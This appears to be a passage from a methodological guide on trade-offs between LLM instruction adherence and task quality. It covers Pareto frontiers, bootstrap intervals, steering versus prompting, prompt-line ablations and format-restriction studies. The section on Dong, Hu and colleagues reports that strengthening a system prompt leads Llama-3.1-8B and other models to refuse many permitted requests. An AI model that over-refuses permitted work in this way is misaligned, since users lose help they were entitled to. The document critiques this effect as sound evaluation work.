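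| Setting | Messages of 100 words or fewer | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No line | 22% | 70% |
| "We prefer" wording | 60% | 69% |
| Original line | 91% | 67% |
| "Must never exceed" wording | 95% | 66% |
| "Must never exceed", three times in capitals | 93% | 64% |
| Original line, contrastive decoding at 0.5 | 93% | 65% |
| Original line, contrastive decoding at 1 | 95% | 61% |
| Original line, contrastive decoding at 2 | 88% | 48% |

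The horizontal axis should show measured adherence, not the strength setting, because methods use different scales for strength. In a comparison of steering methods by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, the settings ran from 0.2 to 5 for some methods and from 5 to 500 for another. A higher setting also doesn't reliably produce more adherence, as *DIAL* (2026) points out.

An instruction can even have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added "Be concise." to the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The average length of its reasoning fell from 1,394 to 1,259 tokens on multilingual exam questions, but rose from 682 to 880 on harmful requests. Reasoning on harmful requests also got longer in the other two models they tried.

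A method can also seem harmless because it has little effect. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, activation steering hardly changed what instruction-tuned models wrote about, and their answers stayed fluent. On a plot of adherence against quality, such a method would stay close to the point for the unsteered model.

Joining each method's points in order of strength makes it easy to see where a curve bends back. In the table, both methods eventually lose adherence and quality together. An incoherent model can't count words reliably, so increasing the strength further stops improving even adherence. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a related pattern with activation steering, where a score combining the target behaviour, instruction following and fluency peaked at moderate strengths.

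### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. With $A$ for adherence and $Q$ for quality, setting $s$ dominates setting $t$ if

$$A(s)\ge A(t), \qquad Q(s)\ge Q(t), \qquad \text{and at least one of these is strict}$$

The Pareto frontier consists of the settings that no other tested setting dominates. In the company's table, the "must never exceed" wording dominates the four settings below it, so the frontier is the first four rows. The company can discard the rest unless it cares about something it hasn't measured.

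A setting can be on the frontier without being good. The prompt without the line is there only because no other setting passes more tasks. Which settings are on the frontier also depends on which measures the company plots.

### Stronger system prompts in Llama-3.1-8B

Dong, Hu and colleagues used contrastive decoding to strengthen the whole system prompt, and tested it on several benchmarks. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

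| Strength | Format constraints met (IFEval, strict) | Maths accuracy as a highly proficient student | Permitted requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 17.9% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 72.5% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 65.5% | 43.9% | 80.7% |

The maths result is clearly a side effect. The system prompt told the model to act as a student who is good at maths, so following it more strictly should not have made the model worse at maths.

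Which strengths are worth keeping depends on the pair of measures:

| Measures compared | Dominance |
|---|---|
| Format constraints and maths | 1 dominates 2 |
| Format constraints and permitted requests | 1 dominates 2 |
| Off-topic refusals and permitted requests | None |
| Off-topic refusals and maths | None |
| Format constraints and off-topic refusals | 1 and 2 both dominate 0 |

The last pair measures adherence but not quality. A team that looked only at that pair would conclude that ordinary decoding was the worst choice, although it had the best maths score and accepted the most permitted requests.

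The pairs that mix benchmarks show how one strength setting affects several tasks. Because the formatting, maths and off-topic tests used different inputs and system prompts, these pairs are not true adherence–quality curves and don't show how much maths ability the model loses by following a formatting rule. Off-topic refusals and permitted requests are a better pair, since both come from the same set of restricted assistants.

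The table gives no error bars. The maths scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 problems. If so, in an unpaired comparison, the 8-point loss at strength 1 is borderline statistically significant, while the 18-point loss at strength 2 is much larger than chance would plausibly produce. The other four models' maths scores changed by between −2.5 and +1.5 points at strength 1 and fell by 7.5 to 17 points at strength 2. The rise and fall in the formatting scores is also unlikely to be chance, because all five models scored higher at strength 1 than at 0 and then fell at 2, four of them to below their starting scores.

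The written account of these results is more favourable than the numbers. Dong, Hu and colleagues write that acceptance of permitted requests "remains stable or even increases" at higher strengths, but it fell in every model. Later in the paper they concede that the method often works by over-refusing. The earlier sentence does fit a second experiment, in which they replaced the generic contrast prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. The appendix has no further acceptance figures, but the two main tables allow a comparison:

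| Model | Accepted at strength 0 | At strength 2, generic contrast | At strength 2, "answers everything" contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% | 25.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8% | 75.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4% | 73.1% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 43.9% | 97.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3% | 61.0% | 93.8% |

However, the second contrast prompt doesn't always increase adherence. As the strength rose from 0 to 3, Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate for off-topic requests fell from 65.5% to 53.4%, because raising the strength made the model more likely to answer any request.

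The average gain on IFEval at strength 1 also differs between the text (5.2 points) and the table (3.1). Dong, Hu and colleagues recommend starting with a strength between 0.5 and 1, which they say doesn't compromise general capabilities. But at strength 1, Llama was already refusing more than a quarter of permitted requests, so a team using that model should measure the lower half of the range before relying on this advice.

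### Comparing two methods at equal adherence

To compare two methods fairly, the company can pick a level of adherence that both reach and compare their quality there. In the company's table, 94% adherence on the wording curve falls between the original line (91% adherence, 67% pass rate) and the "must never exceed" wording (95%, 66%). A straight line between these points gives a pass rate of 66.25% at 94% adherence. The same calculation for contrastive decoding gives 63%, about 3 points lower.

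The company can reach any point on the straight line, on average, by randomly assigning one of the two wordings to each conversation. If it gave a random quarter of its conversations the original wording and the rest the firmer wording, it would expect 94% adherence and a 66.25% pass rate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, make this point about sending requests at random to two models. Random mixing can therefore fill a gap in the frontier, but the company may not want its assistant to behave differently from one conversation to the next. In that case, it has to test settings inside the gap, because quality might drop suddenly there.

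The two curves can be compared only at levels of adherence that both reach. With the generic contrast prompt at strength 1, Llama refused 15.4% of off-topic requests disguised as permitted ones. With the "answers everything" prompt, it never refused more than 4.8%, even at strength 3, so these results don't show how much quality would be lost by reaching 15.4% with that prompt. Extending the curve beyond the tested settings would be guesswork, especially since such curves often bend.

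Another option is to compare the adherence that methods achieve at equal quality. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared ways of making a model more extraverted, pushing each method as far as it could go without lowering text quality. It also found that adding vectors to the activations could beat prompting in open-ended writing, but only with a clear loss of quality.

### Putting intervals on the curve

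Both coordinates of every point are uncertain. The company can estimate the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which imitates drawing new sets of tasks:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Use the same draw for every setting, and recalculate adherence and quality.
3. Recalculate anything else of interest, such as the difference between two methods at 94% adherence.
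4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each result.

If each task has several runs, the company should also resample the runs within each task. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) resampled both questions and reasoning attempts this way. Its intervals are pointwise, so each has a 95% chance of covering the true value at its own point, but the chance that all of them do so at once is lower.

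Using the same draw for every setting matters for the same reason pairing did earlier. An unusually hard draw lowers both methods' curves, so the gap between them varies less than either curve does. Overlapping intervals around the two curves therefore don't show that the methods are equally good, and the company should look at the interval for the difference instead.

The bootstrap can also show how often each setting stays on the frontier. Zeng and colleagues compared ways of shortening Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 400 harmful requests:

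| Method | Average reasoning, in tokens | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 682 | 68.8% |
| "Be concise." in the system prompt | 880 | 63.0% |
| TokenSkip (leaves out tokens) | 500 | 65.3% |
| Training on preferred short answers | 648 | 65.0% |
| L1-Exact (trained to control length) | 553 | 58.8% |
| L1-Max (trained to control length) | 505 | 58.0% |

Only the unchanged model and TokenSkip are on the frontier. This result is less certain than the plotted line suggests, because exactly the same frontier appeared in only 30.8% of 10,000 resamples. One likely reason is that TokenSkip and the model trained on preferred answers differ by a single request out of 400, so a slightly different set of requests can put both on the frontier.

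A cautious way to compare settings is by the lower ends of their intervals. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) does this by recommending combinations of models based on a low estimate of quality and a high estimate of cost. This makes a setting with few runs less likely to rank first by luck, but it doesn't guarantee that a recommended setting is near the true frontier.

### Activation steering compared with prompting

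The largest comparison of such curves is SteerScope, a test suite by Yang, Jiang and colleagues. They tested 23 methods of making a model bring a given concept into its answers, including prompting and further training, on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One of the suite's 15 metrics measures how clearly the answers express the concept, and 11 measure side effects on such things as fluency, mathematics, bias and refusals. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

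No activation-steering method expressed the concept more than prompting did without also having greater side effects on average. The prompt in this comparison was a short instruction that another model had written for each concept. A-PSR, one of the best steering methods, shows the trade-off on the larger model. These are changes on scales from 0 to 2, for English requests:

| Method | Concept expression | Relevance to the request | Fluency |
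|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written prompt | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Fixed, blunter prompt | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 |

Neither A-PSR nor the model-written prompt dominates the other. Someone who needs the concept to be very prominent might reasonably accept the loss of relevance. Each prompt supplies only one point, whereas most steering methods supply a curve, so the study doesn't show how firmer or softer prompts would have done.

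Yang, Jiang and colleagues included a control to check whether pushing the activations in any direction would have similar effects. The simplest steering method uses the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the concept. The control does the same after shuffling the examples between the two groups, so its direction has nothing to do with the concept. On the smaller model, the real direction raised concept expression by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. The shuffled direction changed each by about 0.01 or less.

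That suggests the damage came from the particular direction of the push rather than from pushing the model at all. But two shuffled groups have nearly the same average, so the difference between them is small, and the push may have been much weaker unless the method rescaled it. By contrast, the random vector in Guardieiro and colleagues' jailbreak test had a very large effect.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, got better results for steering. Their method, which SteerScope didn't include, beat a short prompt on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models they tested. Prompting still did better on AxBench, the benchmark most like SteerScope's main task. This doesn't contradict SteerScope, because Xenos and colleagues didn't test for side effects on mathematics, bias or refusals.

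### Combining side effects into one score

To draw a single curve for each method, Yang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the 11 side effects:

$$\text{composite}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on metric } j}{\text{range of metric } j}$$

A-PSR's composite on the larger model was 0.12. That could mean a loss of 12% of the range on every metric, or 66% on two metrics and nothing on the other nine. Improvements count as negative losses, so they can also cancel losses on other metrics.

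Which method looks better can depend on the weights. Suppose that, at equal adherence, method A lowers the company's pass rate by 2 points and raises false refusals by 8, while method B lowers the pass rate by 6 and raises false refusals by 1. With equal weights, the average loss is 5 points for A and 3.5 for B, so B looks better. If the pass rate counts three times as much as false refusals, the average is 3.5 for A and 4.75 for B, so A looks better.

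Yang, Jiang and colleagues checked this by drawing a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, over 99.8% of draws on each model had no method that dominated the prompt. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 92% on the larger model and 89% on the smaller one. Their main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on equal weights, but it may not hold for a team that cares about only one or two side effects. False refusals are a particular concern, because ranking the methods by them gave an order that bore little or no resemblance to the rankings on most other metrics.

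A score that combines adherence and quality can also hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other. Dong, Hu and colleagues' combined score for Llama fell only from 49.9 at strength 1 to 49.0 at strength 2, while the share of permitted requests the model accepted fell from 72.5% to 43.9%. On harmful requests, TokenSkip gets 1.05 on Zeng and colleagues' efficiency score, which counts as a net benefit because shorter reasoning outweighs a 3.5-point loss of safety. Zeng and colleagues report the score separately for each kind of test so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.

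### Choosing a setting without a common unit

The company still has four settings on the frontier and can't rank them, because failed tasks and long messages are measured in different units. One solution is to put a price on each kind of problem. Zellinger and Thomson ask how many dollars an organisation would pay to avoid one error, one second of delay or one refusal to answer. Their prices are rough. For a wrong medical diagnosis, they first give about $1,000 but then calculate $333. They therefore suggest trying a range of prices, since the best choice often stays the same.

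The company doesn't need dollars. It only has to decide how many overlong messages, $v$, are as bad as one failed task. The cost of a setting per 100 tasks, with $A$ and $Q$ in per cent, is then

$$(100-A)+v\,(100-Q)$$

Moving from the original line to the "must never exceed" wording avoids four long messages and causes one more failure, so it is worthwhile only if $v$ is below 4. The same calculation for the other settings gives:

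| One failed task is as bad as | Best setting |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 long messages | "Must never exceed" wording |
| 4 to 15 long messages | Original line |
| 16 to 37 long messages | "We prefer" wording |
| More than 38 long messages | No line |

A failed programming task is probably far worse for a user than reading a long message, so the company may not need an exact value to conclude that it should drop the line.

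This weighted sum can miss settings on the frontier. Suppose three settings have adherence rates of 60%, 75% and 95%, and pass rates of 70%, 66% and 64%. None dominates another, but no value of $v$ makes the middle one best, because a random mixture of the other two would do better on both measures. If the company has ruled out random mixing, it should look at the middle setting separately.

Another solution is to set a floor on quality. For personality and emotion, Xenos and colleagues took the strongest effect among settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85%. They also tried other thresholds, which matters because a small change in the floor can change which setting is chosen. If the company allows a 3-point loss in the pass rate, it can keep the original line, but if it allows only 2 points, it has to use the "we prefer" wording and accept that 40% of messages will be too long.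 It should apply the floor to the lower end of the interval, as in a non-inferiority test.

Whichever rule the company uses, the chosen setting will probably look better than it is. If eight settings were equally good and chance moved each pass rate by about 1.6 points, as in the company's single-run test, the highest-scoring one would score about 2.3 points above its true pass rate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues picked each method's strength on the same data they used to evaluate it, and acknowledge that their results may be somewhat optimistic. The company should run its chosen setting and the prompt without the line again on the held-out tasks, and report the adherence and quality it measures there.

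## Finding which part of the prompt causes a loss

So far the company has tested one line it already suspected. It may also need to know whether another of the prompt's ten lines causes a loss, or whether the word limit does so only when combined with another line. It can remove one line at a time from the full prompt, add one line at a time to an empty prompt, or use a factorial design, which tests combinations of lines.

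### Removing lines and adding them

Removing a line is usually the best place to start, because it shows what the line does in the prompt users have. Anthropic found the harm from its word limit this way. Removing a line also shortens the prompt and moves the lines after it, so the company should then replace any suspect line with a placebo and check that the gain remains.

Adding lines one after another gives results that depend on the order. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, recounts an earlier experiment with a trick question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a role description and added either a background profile, an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result, or both. Jo ran each prompt 20 times.

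| | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reasoning instruction | 0% | 30% |
| With the reasoning instruction | 85% | 95% |

The profile adds 30 points if it goes in first and 10 if it goes in second. Jo's original breakdown credited it with 10. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since a prompt that already scores 85% can gain at most 15 points. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) dealt with the same problem in a robot system by adding components one at a time, then also removing each one from the finished version.

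Removing a line that the model ignores doesn't show what the line would do if the model followed it. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the prompt asked how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take and told the model to report a smaller number than it had calculated. The model ignored the second instruction, so removing it changed none of five answers. When the researchers instead removed the request to convert to hours, one answer in five followed the instruction to report a smaller number. One answer could be chance, but it illustrates how an ignored line might start to affect the answers when another line changes.

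With an open model, the company can screen its lines without generating any new answers. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) scores each part of an agent's context, $c_i$, by how much less likely the agent's actual output becomes without it. For an output with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and a context $\tau$, the score is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tau)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tau\setminus c_i)\Big]$$

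A high score means that the line influenced the output. The company would still have to run the tasks to find out whether the line made the output better or worse.

### Two lines that do harm only together

Suppose the company's prompt also contains the line "Start the final response with a table of every file you changed." This line and the word limit are each harmless alone. When the prompt contains both, the assistant changes fewer files so that the table fits into 100 words, and some of the code then fails its tests. The first column below shows this case, and the other two show other ways a pair of lines could lower the pass rate. All figures are illustrative.

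| | Harmful only together | Each harmful separately | Either one does all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither line | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Word limit only | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Other line only | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Both lines | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Effect of adding the word limit to neither | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Effect of removing the word limit from both | +3 | +3 | 0 |

Adding one line at a time reveals no harm in the first case. Removing one line at a time does reveal it, but the result is the same +3 as when each line causes separate harm. In the third case, which might occur if the other line says "be brief", removing one line at a time reveals no harm because the remaining line still causes it.

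A factorial design runs all four prompts and so distinguishes the three cases. It measures the interaction, which is how much the effect of one line changes when the other is present:

$$I = Y_{\text{both}}-Y_{\text{limit}}-Y_{\text{other}}+Y_{\text{neither}}$$

The interaction is −3 points in the first case, 0 in the second and +3 in the third. If the company has already tested the prompt with each line removed in turn, it only needs to test one more version, with both lines removed. If removing both gains 3 points, the lines do harm only together, whereas a gain of 6 means each does harm separately. Anthropic blamed its word limit "in combination with other prompt changes", but removing only that line could not have shown that the combination was responsible.

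The interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines the noise of four pass rates instead of two. With one run of 200 tasks, its standard error would be about 3.2 points, compared with 2.3 points for the effect of removing one line. The company would need many more runs to be confident about a 3-point interaction.

### The cost of testing ten lines

With ten lines, testing every combination takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ prompts. The cheaper designs leave some combinations out:

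| Design | Prompts | Runs, with 200 tasks once each |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each line in turn | 11 | 2,200 |
| Add each line in turn to an empty prompt | 11 | 2,200 |
| Remove each line and each pair of lines | 56 | 11,200 |
| Fractional factorial | 128 | 25,600 |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 204,800 |

A fractional factorial design uses a balanced selection of the combinations. The 128-prompt version can separate the effects of all ten lines and all 45 pairs, as long as groups of three or more lines have no additional effect. Smaller versions mix the effects of some pairs with each other or with those of single lines.

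Factorial designs use runs efficiently because each run helps test every line. If the company spread 2,200 runs evenly over the combinations, each line would be present in half of them, and the standard error of its average effect would be roughly half the 2.3-point standard error for removing one line. But that effect is averaged over prompts with and without the other lines. In the first case above, the word limit causes a 3-point loss with the table line and none without it, so its average effect is a 1.5-point loss. The effect and the standard error are both about halved, so the design is little better than removing one line for finding this kind of harm.

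The company should therefore start by removing each line in turn, with five runs of each task, which takes 11,000 runs in total. It can then remove the most likely causes together and confirm the result on held-out tasks. If this takes too many runs, it can remove half the lines at once and keep narrowing down, which finds a single harmful line among ten in about four rounds. If removing either half eliminates the whole loss, the harm probably comes from a combination of lines in different halves.

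### Interactions in real prompts

Jo's follow-up found that the effect of the reasoning instruction depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the car wash problem in 100 of 100 attempts when the instruction was the main one in a ten-line prompt. When the instruction was inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model solved the problem in 0 of 20 attempts with one candidate's profile and 6 of 20 with another's.

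Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may make the model answer before it reasons. In one response from a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but Jo never tested it by removing the line. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and lacked the short prompt's advice to think carefully. The experiment shows that the surrounding prompt can stop the reasoning instruction from working, at least on this one question, but it doesn't show which line is responsible.

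McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a factorial design to study the files in which developers leave standing instructions for a coding agent. The target instruction told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan varied four features of the files:

| Feature | Levels | Range of adherence |
|---|---|---|
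| File size | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0–67.7% |
| Position of the instruction | Five, from top to bottom | 61.8–67.7% |
| Number of files | One, two, or two plus files for individual folders | 61.7–68.2% |
| Contradictory instruction in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7–64.1% |

The full design would have had 120 combinations, but McMillan ran 24 conditions, including one with no configuration files, for 50 sessions each. With further sessions on a second codebase and two other models, the study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. It found no detectable effect from any of the four features or the three interactions it tested. It did not test the other pairs, such as file size with a contradictory instruction.

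These results don't rule out moderate effects. The study had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point change, but only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file size. For position and number of files, the largest observed drops were about 6 points and the intervals extend 5.9 points either way, so they include drops of about 12 points. McMillan writes that the results rule out effects above about 6 points, but that figure is only the distance from the middle of each interval to its end.

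Adherence varied much more between tasks, from 45.1% when the agent reorganised a sidebar to 84.4% when it wrote a button. It also declined within sessions. The odds of including the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function, though the pattern was uneven and McMillan noticed it only after seeing the data.

The study measured adherence, so it provides little evidence about side effects. McMillan did check whether sessions with higher adherence passed more or fewer of the task's tests, and found no detectable relationship after adjusting for the task. But the interval for the odds ratio was wide, from 0.57 to 2.73. Comparing test results with and without the target instruction would have been a more direct check.

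### *The Format Tax*

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) contains the most complete staged ablation of instructions to answer in a particular format. They tested ten models with four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. A format should change only how the answer looks, so any loss of accuracy is a side effect.

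The baseline prompt contained only the task. Lee and colleagues then added a grammar, which defines what counts as valid output, or examples of correctly formatted answers, or both. In some runs, they also enforced the grammar during decoding by blocking every token that would break it. They never enforced a format without requesting it, because that produced incoherent output. The design therefore measures only what enforcement adds when the prompt already requests the format.

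Across the six models with downloadable weights, asking for the format with both the grammar and examples lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. McNemar's test found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the effect appeared with the request alone. The other three showed a loss only with enforcement, which is about as many as chance would produce in 72 tests.

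Giving the model more guidance didn't reliably reduce the loss. For Qwen3-32B with JSON, the average loss over the three reasoning tasks was 4.7 points with the grammar, 9.1 with examples and 6.8 with both. Testing only the prompt with both would not have shown that the examples might be increasing the loss.

Many more answers changed than the net loss shows. When the prompt requested a format, models got about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text wrong, and with enforcement they got about 26% wrong. Free-text accuracy averaged 61.5%, so losing 24% of the correct answers would lower accuracy by roughly 15 points. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so the models must have gained about 11 points on questions they had got wrong in free text. Lee and colleagues sampled one answer per question at temperature 1 and did not repeat the free-text run, so most of these changes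 could be sampling noise.

Grading errors initially exaggerated the loss on mathematics. The program that graded the answers sometimes rejected right ones because of their format, such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it expected "3,5,7". Lee and colleagues replaced it with a judge model that checked whether two answers were mathematically equivalent. The average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so grading errors accounted for about a third of the original figure.

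For writing, a judge scored the LaTeX documents both as written and with the markup stripped out. The paper reports that stripping made no meaningful difference, which suggests the writing itself was worse. That is broadly right, but for Qwen3-8B stripping the markup reduced the loss from 13.7 points to 10.1, so the judge may have penalised some of the markup too.

With the request alone, average accuracy rose for three of the four closed models, by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. It fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano. But enforcement with XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics accuracy by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of solving the problem.

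Measuring accuracy also misses some side effects of a format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models questions with many valid answers, such as "Name a tree", and changed only the requested format. Answers became more predictable on average, although only six of the 44 models individually showed a detectable change.

### Two-pass generation as a diagnostic

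Comparing both stages of two-pass generation with an answer written in one pass can show where a loss occurs:

| Free answer | Converted answer | Answer in one pass | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Solving and formatting at the same time |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Writing the answer in the format |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't solve the problem |

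Any one question could fall into a row by chance, so the company should compare accuracy over many questions. Two passes won't help if the model has lost the ability to solve the task or if the format can't express the answer, so if they do recover the loss, the model still had the ability and the combined task interfered with it. Two-pass generation recovered much of the lost length in the word-ban experiment for a similar reason.

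Lee and colleagues found that two passes were significantly more accurate than one in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. On mathematics, for example, Qwen3-8B lost 8 points with one pass and 1 point with two, so most of the loss came from interference.

As an exception, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on logic puzzles fell by 31 points in one pass and 36 in two when it had the LaTeX grammar but no examples. The free answers were as accurate as before, so the two-pass loss came from the conversion. Adding examples eliminated it.

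An extra pass can also improve answers for reasons unrelated to formatting. Qwen3-8B's science score was 7 points higher after two passes than in free text, which recovery from interference can't explain. The model may have corrected some answers on the second pass, or the converted answers may have been easier to parse. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) controlled for an extra turn with an arm that used two turns of ordinary prose. The company could likewise have its assistant rewrite the final message without a word limit, and count only improvement beyond what that rewrite produces as recovery from interference.

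### The dispute over format requests

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started the argument about formats by reporting that format restrictions damaged reasoning. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a critic named Kurt reran the 2024 paper's datasets and found that structured output helped. Kurt blamed the earlier result on prompts that differed in more than format.

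Yuan and colleagues used a causal analysis of GPT-4o to test whether format has an effect. They compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks, repeating each comparison under several versions of the system prompt and combining the results. They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, but these are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two significance thresholds. Format had a significant effect in two of the 24 at the 5% level and three at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce.

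That doesn't show that formats have no effect. On one task, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the difference was not significant, so the test could have missed large effects. On a coding task, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 79.1% with YAML (p = 0.051). Because formats were assigned at random, any detected difference can be attributed to the format, but showing that a format is harmless would require a non-inferiority test.

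Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format does harm mainly when a model is already near the limit of its ability. Fan's main improvement on the earlier designs is a detailed prose arm. It asks for the same analysis as the JSON prompt, such as the known values, the approach and a check of the answer, but leaves the layout free. This separates the effect of the extra demands from the effect of JSON. These are the averages on 100 hard mathematics problems:

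| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

For Haiku, the token limit caused most of the loss. At 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON answers hit the limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased its JSON accuracy to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below the short prompt and higher than the prose arm at the old limit. Fan's results therefore don't establish that JSON itself harms Haiku. They are stronger evidence of harm for GPT-4o-mini, which never hit the limit and barely improved when Fan raised it.

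Differences in set-up can also explain why Haiku lost accuracy in Fan's main test but not in Lee and colleagues':

| Set-up | Change in Haiku 4.5's mathematics accuracy with JSON |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, two fields, 8,192 tokens | +1.1 points |
| Fan, two fields | +4.3 points |
| Fan, detailed fields, 2,048 tokens | −36.2 points |
| Fan, detailed fields, 8,192 tokens | −4.7 points |

Neither study found a loss when the format had only two fields. In Fan's tests, more detailed formats generally did more harm to the weaker models, but they also made the prompt longer and asked for more content, so the tests don't show which of these caused the harm.

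The two studies differ more directly on the strongest models. Lee and colleagues found that recent closed models mostly avoid the loss, while Fan suggests that their tasks were too easy to reveal it. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems. It also lost 4 points on science questions. Neither drop was statistically significant. Pooling the two gave a p-value of 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results, and the pooled result was no longer significant when a third, much harder test was added.

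Fan's evidence that Sonnet can handle detailed JSON is also uncertain. Sonnet scored 93% with it in one batch, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's servers. But Sonnet's scores with simpler prompts stayed the same, so whatever the cause, the detailed format lowered Sonnet's score substantially in the later tests.

The conclusion that enforcement causes little loss has a separate problem. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026; not the Lee of *The Format Tax*) points out that an enforced grammar controls both which tokens a model can write and where it stops. Comparing enforced with free output can't separate these two effects. The study gave small Qwen3 models a list of tools, along with requests that none of the tools could handle, so the right answer was "None". A third arm let the model choose its words freely but stopped it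 after its first line.

For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered accuracy by 20.0 points, and restricting the answers to the tool names or "None" raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and last arms would have shown a loss of 0.5 points and hidden both effects. The restriction helped mostly by making answers readable. Of the 698 responses it changed from wrong to right, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

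The total effect of enforcement on these requests was a significant loss of accuracy in four of the six combinations of model and language, up to 29.5 points. But on requests that did need a tool, enforcement raised accuracy in all six. *The Format Tax* explicitly excluded tool calls, where a grammar can limit what the model can answer as well as how it writes the answer, so these results don't contradict it. They do mean that its 1.6-point figure combines two effects of unknown size.

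The company would face the same problem if it enforced its word limit by cutting off the assistant's final message. Users could then lose information because the assistant left it out or because the software removed it. To tell which, the company would need four arms: the unchanged prompt, the line alone, the cut-off alone, and both together.
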